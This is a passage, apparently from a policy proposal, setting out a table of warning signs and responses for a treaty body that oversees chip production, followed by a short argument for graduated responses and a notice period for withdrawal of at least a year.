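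| Wafer counts do not match, or a batch fails far more tests than usual | Freeze the batch, keep the machine records and call the technical panel |
| The foundry changes owner | Vet the new owner, with the right to end the contract and keep the process documents |
| A government sanctions the treaty body's staff or suppliers | Go to arbitration at once and pay those affected from the deposit |
| A party gives notice that it will leave the treaty | Deliver all finished chips owed to the remaining parties before the notice expires |

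Most of these will sometimes happen for innocent reasons, such as a bad batch at a new plant or a form lost by a visa office. The early responses are therefore small, easy to reverse, and made without accusing anyone. A notice of withdrawal, however, is deliberate. ReCAAP's 180-day notice period would barely cover one production run, so the treaty should require at least a year, although a government that wants to leave may stop cooperating as soon as it gives notice.
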